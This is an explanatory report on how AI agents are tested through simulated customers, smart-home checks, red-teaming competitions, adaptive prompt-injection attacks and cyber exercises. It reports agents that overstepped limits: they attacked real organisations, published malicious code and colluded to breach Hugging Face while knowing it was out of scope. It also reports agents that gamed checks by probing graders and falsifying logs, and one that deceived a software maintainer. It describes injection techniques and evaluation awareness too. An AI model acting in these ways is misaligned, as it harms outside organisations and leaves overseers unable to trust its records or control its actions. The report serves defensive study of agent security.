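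A continuation can look real to a judge and still give the wrong rate of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues therefore also had GPT-5.4 redo its own tasks, and the rates were similar to those in the real runs. The realism score may not carry over to the next model. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the judge identified the real run 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used the new model itself as the judge and reports that it picked the simulated run as the real one in only 42% of comparisons.

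GPT-5.6 provided a partial check of the rehearsal's predictions on real agent work. The simulation predicted that the model's actions would be seriously objectionable more often than GPT-5.5's, and monitoring of its use inside OpenAI showed a rise of similar size. In one such case, a user had authorized the deletion of three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking. The match supports using the method to rank two agents on this kind of failure. However, some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an earlier version of GPT-5.6, so the rehearsal included some of the new model's traffic. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' work differs from that of its customers.

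### Choosing between versions with simulated customers

Nubank, a Brazilian bank, uses rehearsal to decide which versions of its customer-service agents deserve a trial with real customers. Its simulator, Snowglobe, comes from the company Guardrails AI. Two of the 16 people who wrote *Screen Before You Serve* work for that company and the rest for Nubank, so the evidence comes from the product's vendor and its customer. In that paper, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) describe this screening procedure:

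1. Run the current agent with simulated customers and keep the conversations as a baseline.
2. State what a proposed change should improve and what result would count as success.
3. Run the changed agent with the same simulator settings, and score both sets of conversations with the same checks.
4. If the change meets the criterion, make it eligible for a live A/B test, in which some real customers get the new version and others the old one. If not, revise or reconsider it.

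A language model simulates both the customer and the results of the agent's tool calls. It follows rules for keeping those results consistent with one another, but does not maintain a database.

Alcobaça and colleagues checked the simulator by comparing 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for each of four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries. The table gives the average failure rate on five checks, such as whether the agent wrongly failed to reissue a card. The last column comes from a simpler simulator without Snowglobe's planning, in which one language model plays the customer and another plays the tools.

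| Version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The simpler simulator ranked the best version last. This favors Snowglobe, but the comparison covers only four versions. Of the 24 possible rankings, four are either correct or have one neighboring pair swapped, so a random ranking would do at least as well as Snowglobe one time in six.

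Snowglobe predicted the failure rates less accurately than the ranking. It predicted a gap of 25 percentage points between the best and worst versions, but the real gap was 14. The simulated customers also behaved differently from real ones. They wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers. Seven experts who read a mix of 100 real and simulated conversations correctly identified 84% of the real ones and 70% of the simulated ones.

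Nubank then used the procedure on a successor agent that handles a wider range of card requests. In simulation, the fifth of five versions had the lowest rate of unnecessary transfers to human staff, 16.0% compared with 22.4% for the first. In the live test that followed, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher than with the old card-delivery agent. Customer satisfaction, scored from −100 to 100, was 36.7 points higher.

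The live test doesn't show whether the simulation ranked the five versions correctly, because it compared the new agent with the older one. Some of the improvement may come from the wider range of requests the new agent can handle.

A second live test is more informative. Nubank wanted to replace the new agent's OpenAI model with an open-weight one, and it screened 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. It chose Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which left fewer conversations incomplete than the OpenAI model (22.6% versus 37.6%) but failed information-retrieval checks far more often (35.2% versus 2.4%). The team improved the instructions to reduce that weakness before the live test. In the live test, the share of customers who finished without human help rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

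Both changes that passed the screen did well with customers. Alcobaça and colleagues report no live tests of changes that failed it, so we don't know how many good changes it rejected. The study supports using simulation to choose candidates for a live test, with moderate evidence that it can rank them, but not treating simulated failure rates as forecasts. The screen also found faults in the agents' setup. One configuration, for example, lacked the software needed to interpret tool calls, though this is a familiar kind of fault.

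Simulation is appealing largely because it is fast. A batch of 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes on average. Nubank spent about 21 days on each version of the old agent and 4.4 days on each version of the new one, though starting from the old agent's instructions and tools probably helped.

The simulation stops at the tool boundary, where the agent's request would go to the bank's own systems. If the agent asks for a replacement card, the simulator returns a plausible confirmation without contacting the real card system. The rehearsal therefore can't show whether that system would respond slowly, save the wrong address or send two cards.

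### Lights that passed in simulation and failed in a real home

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, measured what can happen beyond that boundary. They ran matching commands in SimuHome, a smart-home simulator, and on real lights. They use the term false clearance for a command that passes a check in simulation but fails the same check on the real device. The risk of false clearance is

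P(fails on the real device | passed in simulation).

All 240 light commands in their main comparison passed in the simulator. The results in the real home depended on what the researchers checked and when:

| Check | Failures among 240 passes |
|---|---|
| The command's immediate result shows that it is complete | 240 |
| The home's software reports the correct state after a set delay | 20 |
| A camera sees the correct state after a set delay | 42 |
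| The light is in the correct state once everything has settled | 0 |

The camera failures all came from commands to switch a light off, in checks made up to a quarter of a second after the command. The lights did go out, but more slowly than in the simulator. Checking only the final state would have missed the problem, and every command would have failed if only the immediate result had been checked.

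Zhan and colleagues chose lamps for the experiment because a brief delay is harmless with a lamp. It could matter more if an agent switched off a heater and based its next action on a status that was not yet true. The 42 failures were 17.5% of passes, but this is not a general failure rate for smart homes, because the researchers chose the delays. The pattern was similar when a language-model agent planned the actions itself. In that test, 12 of the 32 passes failed the camera check, and none failed once the light had settled.

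Before each session, the researchers checked that the camera could clearly distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one. Bright midday light and dusk made some sessions unusable. The researchers excluded these and recorded the missing evidence as an abstention, so it could not count as agreement with the simulator.

### Which passes deserve less trust?

The failures were regular enough that Zhan and colleagues tried to predict them. They grouped their measurements by the type of check, by details such as whether the light was going on or off, and by the route from command to device. If *k* of the *n* passes in a group failed on the real device, they estimated the group's risk as

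(*k* + ½) / (*n* + 1).

The added half keeps the estimate away from zero when there is little evidence, so a group with no failures in nine trials gets a risk of 5%. The researchers then held these estimates fixed and applied them to a route they had not yet measured physically, in which a door sensor switches a lamp on or off. Where the exact group had no data, the method used the rate of a broader one. The original passes in this test came from the home's real software connected to virtual devices, so the test is weaker evidence about passes from a full simulator such as SimuHome.

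The table compares four ways of predicting failure. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, with failure counting as 1 and success as 0, so lower is better.

| Prediction method | First 3 sessions | Next 8 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every pass (1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Failure rates by route and delay | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Lookup of past delays for each device and action | 0.164 | 0.034 |
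| SimVerity's grouped estimates | 0.111 | 0.088 |

Across all 11 sessions, SimVerity's estimates beat the lookup of rates by route and delay, but the lookup did better in seven of the eight later sessions. The first three sessions took place in natural, changing light, while curtains controlled the light in the other eight. Zhan and colleagues hypothesize that a record of past delays works best when conditions stay the same, and that grouped estimates may cope better when they change, but their data can't settle this. The test covered only 132 trials in one home, and six of the eight later sessions produced identical results, so those six add less evidence than six distinct results would.

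The study therefore supports predicting which passes to distrust in a home that someone has already measured, but it does not show that the same risks apply in other homes. At two other sites, an office and a second home, the immediate, reported and final states were correct after every pass. The lamps' software there waited for the device to confirm a change before reporting it, which removed the misleading interval. The cameras at those sites could not time changes of less than a second, so the experiment couldn't show whether the lights themselves also lagged.

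Adding a second simulator did not help find false clearances. Zhan and colleagues compared SimuHome with another program, S5-HES, on 160 commands for which they had physical results. The two programs gave the same result for every command that both could evaluate, and both passed commands that had failed on camera. S5-HES looked slightly safer only because its clock advances in steps of a tenth of a second, so it gave no result at the shortest delay. Agreement between simulators is weak evidence when both leave out the same physical process.

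## What does red-teaming find, and do the repairs last?

Replayed conversations and simulated customers show how an agent handles ordinary requests. They show much less about how it handles an attacker, who looks for conditions the agent did not practice. Suppose a shop's refund agent follows a hidden instruction in only one of 10,000 possible wordings. If the wordings were chosen at random, the agent would fail on average once in 10,000 such messages. But an attacker can keep trying until one wording works, then send only that one to this shop and any other that uses the same agent. Red-teaming imitates the attacker's search so that developers can find the weakness first.

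Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its working material as text in the same input. When the refund agent opens a customer's email, its input contains the shop's policy, the customer's complaint and any text hidden in the email. Developers train models to rank these sources, an approach that *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) calls the instruction hierarchy. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text returned by a tool ranks lowest. But the model learns this ranking from examples, and a sufficiently convincing text can still make the model ignore it. Researchers call an injection indirect when it is hidden in material the agent reads, such as the email, and direct when the attacker writes to the agent as its user.

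### Public competitions to break AI agents

The security company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a public red-teaming competition in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models. Each of the 44 scenarios had simulated tools, a set of rules and a specific violation to bring about, such as disclosing another patient's medical records. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. Automated judges graded the attempts, and human experts handled appeals.

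More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.4% of the total, and every model failed repeatedly. The organizers report an average success rate of 12.7% because they divided by user sessions rather than attempts. On their measure, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. Participants chose their own methods and targets, so this was not a controlled comparison.

The organizers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. One attack per target behavior caused violations in 20 to 60% of behaviors, depending on the model. With ten attacks per behavior, most models came close to 100%. The attacks had all worked before, so these rates show how far an attacker can get by reusing other people's discoveries.

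A later, harder round in late 2025 required each attack to cause the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind because participants, unlike most real attackers, could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

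When 2,679 successful attacks were rerun to see which transfer between models, the 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a strong agent with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore make it look more secure than it is. Some weaknesses were shared across many models and scenarios. One template, which presented the task as part of a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

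The competition now runs regularly, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. By autumn, old attacks from the competition had largely stopped working on the strongest models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that these attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Repairs against known attacks can evidently last, but attackers can still look for new ones.

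### What happened when attackers adapted to published defenses

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against attackers who adapted to them. Some of the defenses were designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden material from a model. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing with fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose search programs not adapted to the defense.

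Nasr and colleagues attacked defended models with a program that proposed candidate texts, tried them on the model, scored the results and used the scores to produce the next candidates. Most defenses failed against it more than 90% of the time. The failure rates of two defenses that add reminders or markers to the model's input rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%. The failure rate of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters that scan text for injections, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

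Keeping a defense's workings secret helped only a little. A defense called MELON runs the model a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls. The search beat MELON 76% of the time with no information about how the defense worked, and 95% of the time with full information.

These attackers had large computing budgets, and the attacks on filters used the filter's confidence score as feedback. A real attacker might lack these advantages. But people with less information did even better in a competition with more than 500 participants. Collectively, they broke every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search broke 69%. Because this compares hundreds of people with one program, it doesn't show that a typical person is better than the program at breaking these scenarios.

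The study also suggests that some repairs fail because a model trained on a fixed set of attacks learns to resist that set, and the next attacker uses something else. Nasr and colleagues point to earlier work on image classifiers, where training gave meaningful protection only when a program kept producing new attacks against the current version of the model. Even then, it protected only against the kinds of attack the program could produce.

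### Training an attacker and retraining the agent

OpenAI uses a loop of this kind for its Atlas browser's agent, which can click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that drafts an attack, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the copy's reasoning and actions, and revises the attack. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

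GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a more powerful attacker from the same line of work. Wallace and colleagues trained it together with the models it attacks, called defenders:

1. Choose a task for the defender and one place where an outsider could plausibly put text, such as the body of an email.
2. Give the attacker a goal, such as making the defender delete a folder or send private data elsewhere.
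3. Let the attacker try drafts on the defender, study the results and submit a final version.
4. Give the attacker no reward if the final version breaks the rules, for example by changing something an outsider could not control.
5. Insert a valid attack and let the defender continue its task.
6. Reward the attacker if it achieved its goal, and the defender if it resisted and completed the user's task. Update both by reinforcement learning, and repeat.

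The defender's reward includes completing the user's task, because an agent that refused everything would be secure but useless. The loop also needs a variety of defenders. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks.

In a copy of the late-2025 competition, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. GPT-Red also practiced on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

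OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One family of attacks that imitates the agent's own reasoning worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and now works less than 10%. None of the human attacks from the late-2025 competition worked on GPT-5.6, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success. GPT-Red's direct injections succeed 0.05% of the time. Its indirect injections succeed in fewer than 4% of attempts in the competition's scenarios, without the additional safeguards of a finished product.

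The low rates come partly from testing GPT-5.6 against the same attacker used in its training. Wallace and colleagues also kept some of the strongest attacks, and all of agentic coding, out of that training. On these held-out tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Grading errors account for some of the failures, but the protection clearly carried over only partly to attacks and tasks it had not trained on.

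Anthropic combines training with other safeguards for its browser agent. In its August 2025 pilot, it reported that mitigations had cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. That November, it described using reinforcement learning on simulated web pages that contain injections, classifiers that scan all untrusted content before the model reads it, and a human red team. Anthropic tested the agent with an automated attacker that combines known techniques and gets 100 attempts per environment.

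| Model | Model alone | With the earlier safeguards | With the improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

In this test, the improved safeguards reduced the rate more than the change of model did. Anthropic's later figures look worse. VentureBeat reported in June 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts across 129 browser environments, before safeguards were applied. This doesn't show that the newer model is weaker, since a stronger attacker or harder environments would also raise the rate.

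### How many attempts does the attacker get?

Anthropic's 1.4% is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With Anthropic's 1.4%, it would be 76%.

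The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it overestimates the risk when repeated attempts tend to have the same result. Suppose an agent always fails in one of 100 environments and never fails in the others. Its average failure rate is 1% per attempt, but 100 attempts in a randomly chosen environment also have only a 1% chance of causing a failure, because repeating an attempt in the same environment gives the same result. The formula underestimates the risk when the attacker learns from each failure. Wallace and colleagues gave the same attacking model equal numbers of independent and sequential attempts, letting it revise its attack after each result in the sequential ones. The sequential attempts broke the defender in more cases, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts.

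A more useful figure is the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeds within a stated number of attempts. Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measured this in 100 scenarios. In one, the user asks the agent to book a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent record a blood pressure reading. They chose harmless goals like this so that a model could not pass just by recognizing danger. The attacker was 16 copies of a language model that shared notes and had up to 20 attempts each, or 320 in total. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which an attack succeeded.

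| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 92 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94 | 99 | 99 |

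Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, shows no failures in the first column but fails in a third of the scenarios in the last. The columns differ only in the attacker's ability and the number of attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a success rate of 13% after 150 attempts would rise to about 26% after 320. The actual rate was 34%, which suggests that the later attempts were more effective, although with 100 scenarios some of the difference may be chance.

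The table describes models without the filters and other defenses used in products. In a separate test, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with those defenses switched on. A weaker attacker with 25 attempts succeeded in six of 80 older scenarios. Because the scenarios and the attacker were different, this doesn't show how much the defenses contributed.

Published figures often leave out the number of attempts. VentureBeat noted in early 2026 that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 did not show how success rates change with repeated attempts, and that Google's report on Gemini 3 gave no absolute rates.

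### Making attacks expensive and limiting what they can achieve

Developers who train against attacks do not usually claim to be able to stop them all. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its goal as making attacks harder and more expensive, and OpenAI writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Training works by this standard. If the success rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, an attacker making independent attempts needs 1,000 on average instead of 100, which gives the developer more chances to notice the attack. SecurityWeek reports that the success rate of one adaptive attack on an email agent fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5.

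Kurakin and colleagues found that attacks on Gemini 4 Argon by the openly available models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 succeeded in only about 3% of scenarios within 150 attempts, so an attacker would have needed a frontier model to do much better. That protection weakens as stronger models become available. Cost is also a poor deterrent when an attack can be reused. Spending $10,000 to find an injection may not be worthwhile for one inbox, but it could be for 100,000.

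The other approach is to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what the agent can then do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends that organizations concentrate on reducing the impact of attacks, according to Tech Digest. Dziemian and colleagues also argue for designs that restrict an agent's abilities and prevent untrusted text from controlling which actions it takes. A common principle is least privilege, which means giving each tool only the permissions its job requires. Qi and colleagues include it among the basic parts of an agent system. For example, if a refund agent can return money only to the original card, and only up to the price of the order, a thief gains very little from a successful injection.

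Anthropic's pilot had limits of this kind. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reports that users could restrict the agent to certain websites and had to confirm purchases and other high-risk actions, and that the agent could not open financial sites. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to give it narrow instructions. These precautions make an agent less convenient, since much of its value comes from acting in a user's accounts without constant supervision.

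A limit also has to be set at the right level. The vending machine in OpenAI's office had a minimum price of 50 cents, and GPT-Red drove the price down to it. Checking actions one at a time can also fail. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals. Each is a routine administrative step, but together they amount to a ransomware attack.

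## What goes wrong when an agent confuses a test with real work?

Red-teaming is informative only if the agent behaves as it would in real work. An agent that recognizes a test may be more careful than it is with customers, in which case a good result does not show how it will treat them. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat real systems as part of a test. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in security exercises had acted against real organizations. Some of those agents believed the targets were simulated, and others knew they were real.

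### Recognizing a test and acting on it

Evaluation awareness distorts a result only if the model both recognizes tests and behaves differently when it does. Suppose an agent believes it is being tested in a share *r* of tests and, mistakenly, in a share *f* of real tasks. It misbehaves at rate *a* when it believes it is in a test and at rate *b* when it does not. If tests and work are otherwise alike, the test understates the real rate of misbehavior by

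(*r* − *f*) × (*b* − *a*).

If an agent recognizes 90% of tests as tests and mistakes 5% of real work for a test, its test results can understate how often it misbehaves. An agent that never misbehaves when it believes it is being tested, but does so in 2% of cases when it believes the work is real, will misbehave in 0.2% of tests and 1.9% of real work. The two rates would be equal if the agent behaved the same whatever it believed. Making tests look more like real work brings the rates closer, because the agent is less able to tell the two apart.

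In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) had models classify finished transcripts as tests or real use, as OpenAI later did in its replay study. They used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Models and people both did better on agent transcripts than on chats.

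A model that can tell a test from real work when asked may never consider the question while working. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere therefore also search the reasoning a model writes during a test for signs that it suspects one, but this misses any suspicion the model does not write down.

A third approach alters the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) identifies a direction in these activations that separates test-like inputs from ordinary ones. Pushing the activations toward the test-like side made three open models, two from the Olmo3 family and one from Qwen3, express more awareness of being evaluated. A judge's average score for this awareness rose by up to about 0.7 for the smaller Olmo3 model but only 0.2 for the larger one. The signal can therefore cause a model to mention a test, but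 the size of the effect varies widely, so a model's silence is weak evidence that the signal is absent. Very strong pushes can also damage a model's general performance, which makes their effects hard to interpret.

The evidence above is about whether models recognize tests. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has more useful evidence that they act on that recognition. The company reported that the model recognized many alignment tests and generally behaved unusually well once it had. When researchers suppressed internal representations linked to recognition, misaligned behavior increased in some cases, which suggests that recognition was partly causing the good behavior. The correlation alone would not show this, since the most obvious tests may also be the easiest to pass.

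### Real companies mistaken for part of an exercise

In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic uses such exercises to measure a model's hacking ability before release, and runs them without the filters and monitoring that protect its products. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises provided by Irregular, a security testing company. The prompt described the models' environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look for the flag. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

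Models broke into the systems of three real organizations in six runs.

| Model | Runs | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The target was real, though in two runs it decided that the company must be part of the exercise | Continued every time |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | The internet might be real, but was probably simulated | Continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | The target was simulated, then that it was real | Stopped, after breaking in |

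Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Early in the run, it reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. But it then concluded that the setting was staged, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The model presumably expected an earlier date because its training data ended before then. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. When automated scanners installed it, Mythos 5 mistook them for scripted characters in the exercise.

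In that run, the model apparently acted as it did because it believed it was in a test. Opus 4.7 recognized that the systems were real and carried on anyway, so a correct belief does not guarantee that a model will stop. Anthropic suggests the pattern is consistent with newer models responding better, but warns against drawing conclusions from so few cases. Each model also faced a different scenario, and two of them appear in only one run each.

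The company reviewed 141,006 runs and found these six, or about one in 23,500. This rate does not measure how likely an agent is to attack a real system once it finds one, because the six do not include runs in which an agent reached a real system and left it alone.

An OpenAI model made a similar mistake in Irregular's exercises. According to OpenAI (2026), the name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and the model attacked the real website. Models from two developers failed in the same environment, which supports Anthropic's view that this was closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's goals.

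Anthropic's incidents began in April, but the company found them only in July, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to look. Neither of the two affected organizations it could reach had noticed anything. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It plans to monitor transcripts continuously, check its vendors' environments more rigorously and train models to show more restraint. Irregular paused the exercises and added safeguards.

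### An exercise with the internet deliberately switched on

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

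In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These proportions are not reliable failure rates because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left online.

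OpenAI explains that the prompt listed the networks agents were allowed to attack and some that were off limits, but gave no rules for using the open internet. No technical control enforced limits on that use, and nobody monitored the runs as they happened. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. Faulty instructions cannot be the whole explanation, since agents sometimes overstepped even when their instructions were correct.

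It is less clear than in Anthropic's cases whether the agents thought their targets were real, and AISI calls the evidence mixed. When someone challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It may have been knowingly deceiving a person, or playing an attacker in what it took to be a simulation.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) was not surprised by the attacks, because the agents had open internet access and no classifiers. AISI admits that it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It now plans to require a justification for internet access, restrict which sites agents can reach, and monitor runs live so that it can block actions.

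### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

The Hugging Face incident began in an exercise that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents' isolation depended partly on a shared server that supplied software packages. Agents used this server to exchange messages, which nobody had intended, and then to reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

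METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, studied the agents' reasoning on site at OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. METR found no agent that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One agent noted that its user had authorized only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a person and none that did. These counts are approximate because METR relied heavily on AI models to search the transcripts.

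The agents knew they were being graded, and this influenced what they did. They wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained each flag. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 appeared to want information about the grader. Agents also developed ways to falsify the record of their actions.

METR and OpenAI differ on how far this went. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all apparently small trials. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR had not seen OpenAI's account before publication, so neither document resolves the disagreement. The disagreement matters for testing in general because developers normally judge an agent's behavior from such records.

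Impossible tasks were one cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Training was another cause. OpenAI found that earlier agents had sometimes earned rewards by going outside the intended limits. This reward hacking made such behavior more likely.

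OpenAI had warnings before the main incident. In May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decided it did not have to stop. In early July, OpenAI took the compromised server offline and fixed the flaws it had found, then resumed cyber tests on July 7, a day before the main incident began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the signs could have triggered an earlier response.

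The company then shut down the research model mainly responsible, along with related models, and removed the package server from its research environment. It is adding several independent layers of network isolation and a monitor that reads agents' reasoning during training and tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

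### Why realism and containment pull against each other

Testers have good reasons to make an exercise realistic: a hacking test without internet access may underestimate what an attacker could do with it, and an artificial setting makes a test easier to recognize. But realistic details also make it harder for an agent to notice that it has left the test. Practice networks usually contain convincing companies, as Anthropic points out, so an agent can't conclude that a target is real because it looks convincing. Agents that have practiced in many such networks may learn that realistic surroundings are usually staged.

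An agent that is unsure could weigh the two possible mistakes. Let *q* be the probability that the target is real, *v* the value of continuing if it is simulated, and *h* the harm if it is real. Continuing is worthwhile only if

(1 − *q*)*v* > *qh*, or equivalently *q* < *v*/(*v* + *h*).

If the harm would be 1,000 times the value, the agent should stop once the probability that the system is real exceeds about 0.1%. So Mythos 5 needed to be almost certain that the registry was simulated, and a surprising date was far too little evidence for that. Anthropic also thinks the model went too far, regardless of what it believed.

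An agent that stops whenever a target might be real will leave many realistic exercises unfinished. Its developers may then underestimate what it could do for someone who overrode its caution.

Accurate instructions are the easiest remedy. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone online if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the software and standing instructions it uses in its products could reduce agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Those experiments changed both at once, so they do not show how much the instructions contributed. Instructions are also unreliable as a final safeguard, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face already knew it was out of scope.

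Technical barriers, if they hold, work whether the agent thinks it is in a test or doing real work. AISI's principle is that containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect it. OpenAI applies the same principle by separating layers, so that a flaw in one shared server should no longer open the whole environment. Exceptions to these barriers will need the most attention. OpenAI still plans to let some agents use a controlled service for web content, and in May agents used a service of this kind to change material on Hugging Face. Testers could replace live websites with local copies, but they would then learn less about how an agent uses the real internet.

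Live monitoring limits the damage when a barrier fails. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents' activity had begun three days earlier. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That result is retrospective, covers a known case, and depends on agents writing their plans openly, as these did. The alert in June had reached staff in time, so the new rule about pausing may matter as much as better detection.

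AISI also plans to check that every task has a permitted solution. That would remove one source of pressure to break the rules, although METR notes that it is not always easy to tell whether a software flaw can be exploited. Customers will sometimes ask for the impossible, and developers who remove every impossible task from their tests will not find out whether an agent admits defeat or looks for a forbidden workaround. They still need some of these tasks, in an environment with no route to outside systems.

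## What do trial runs in working businesses and simulated markets show?

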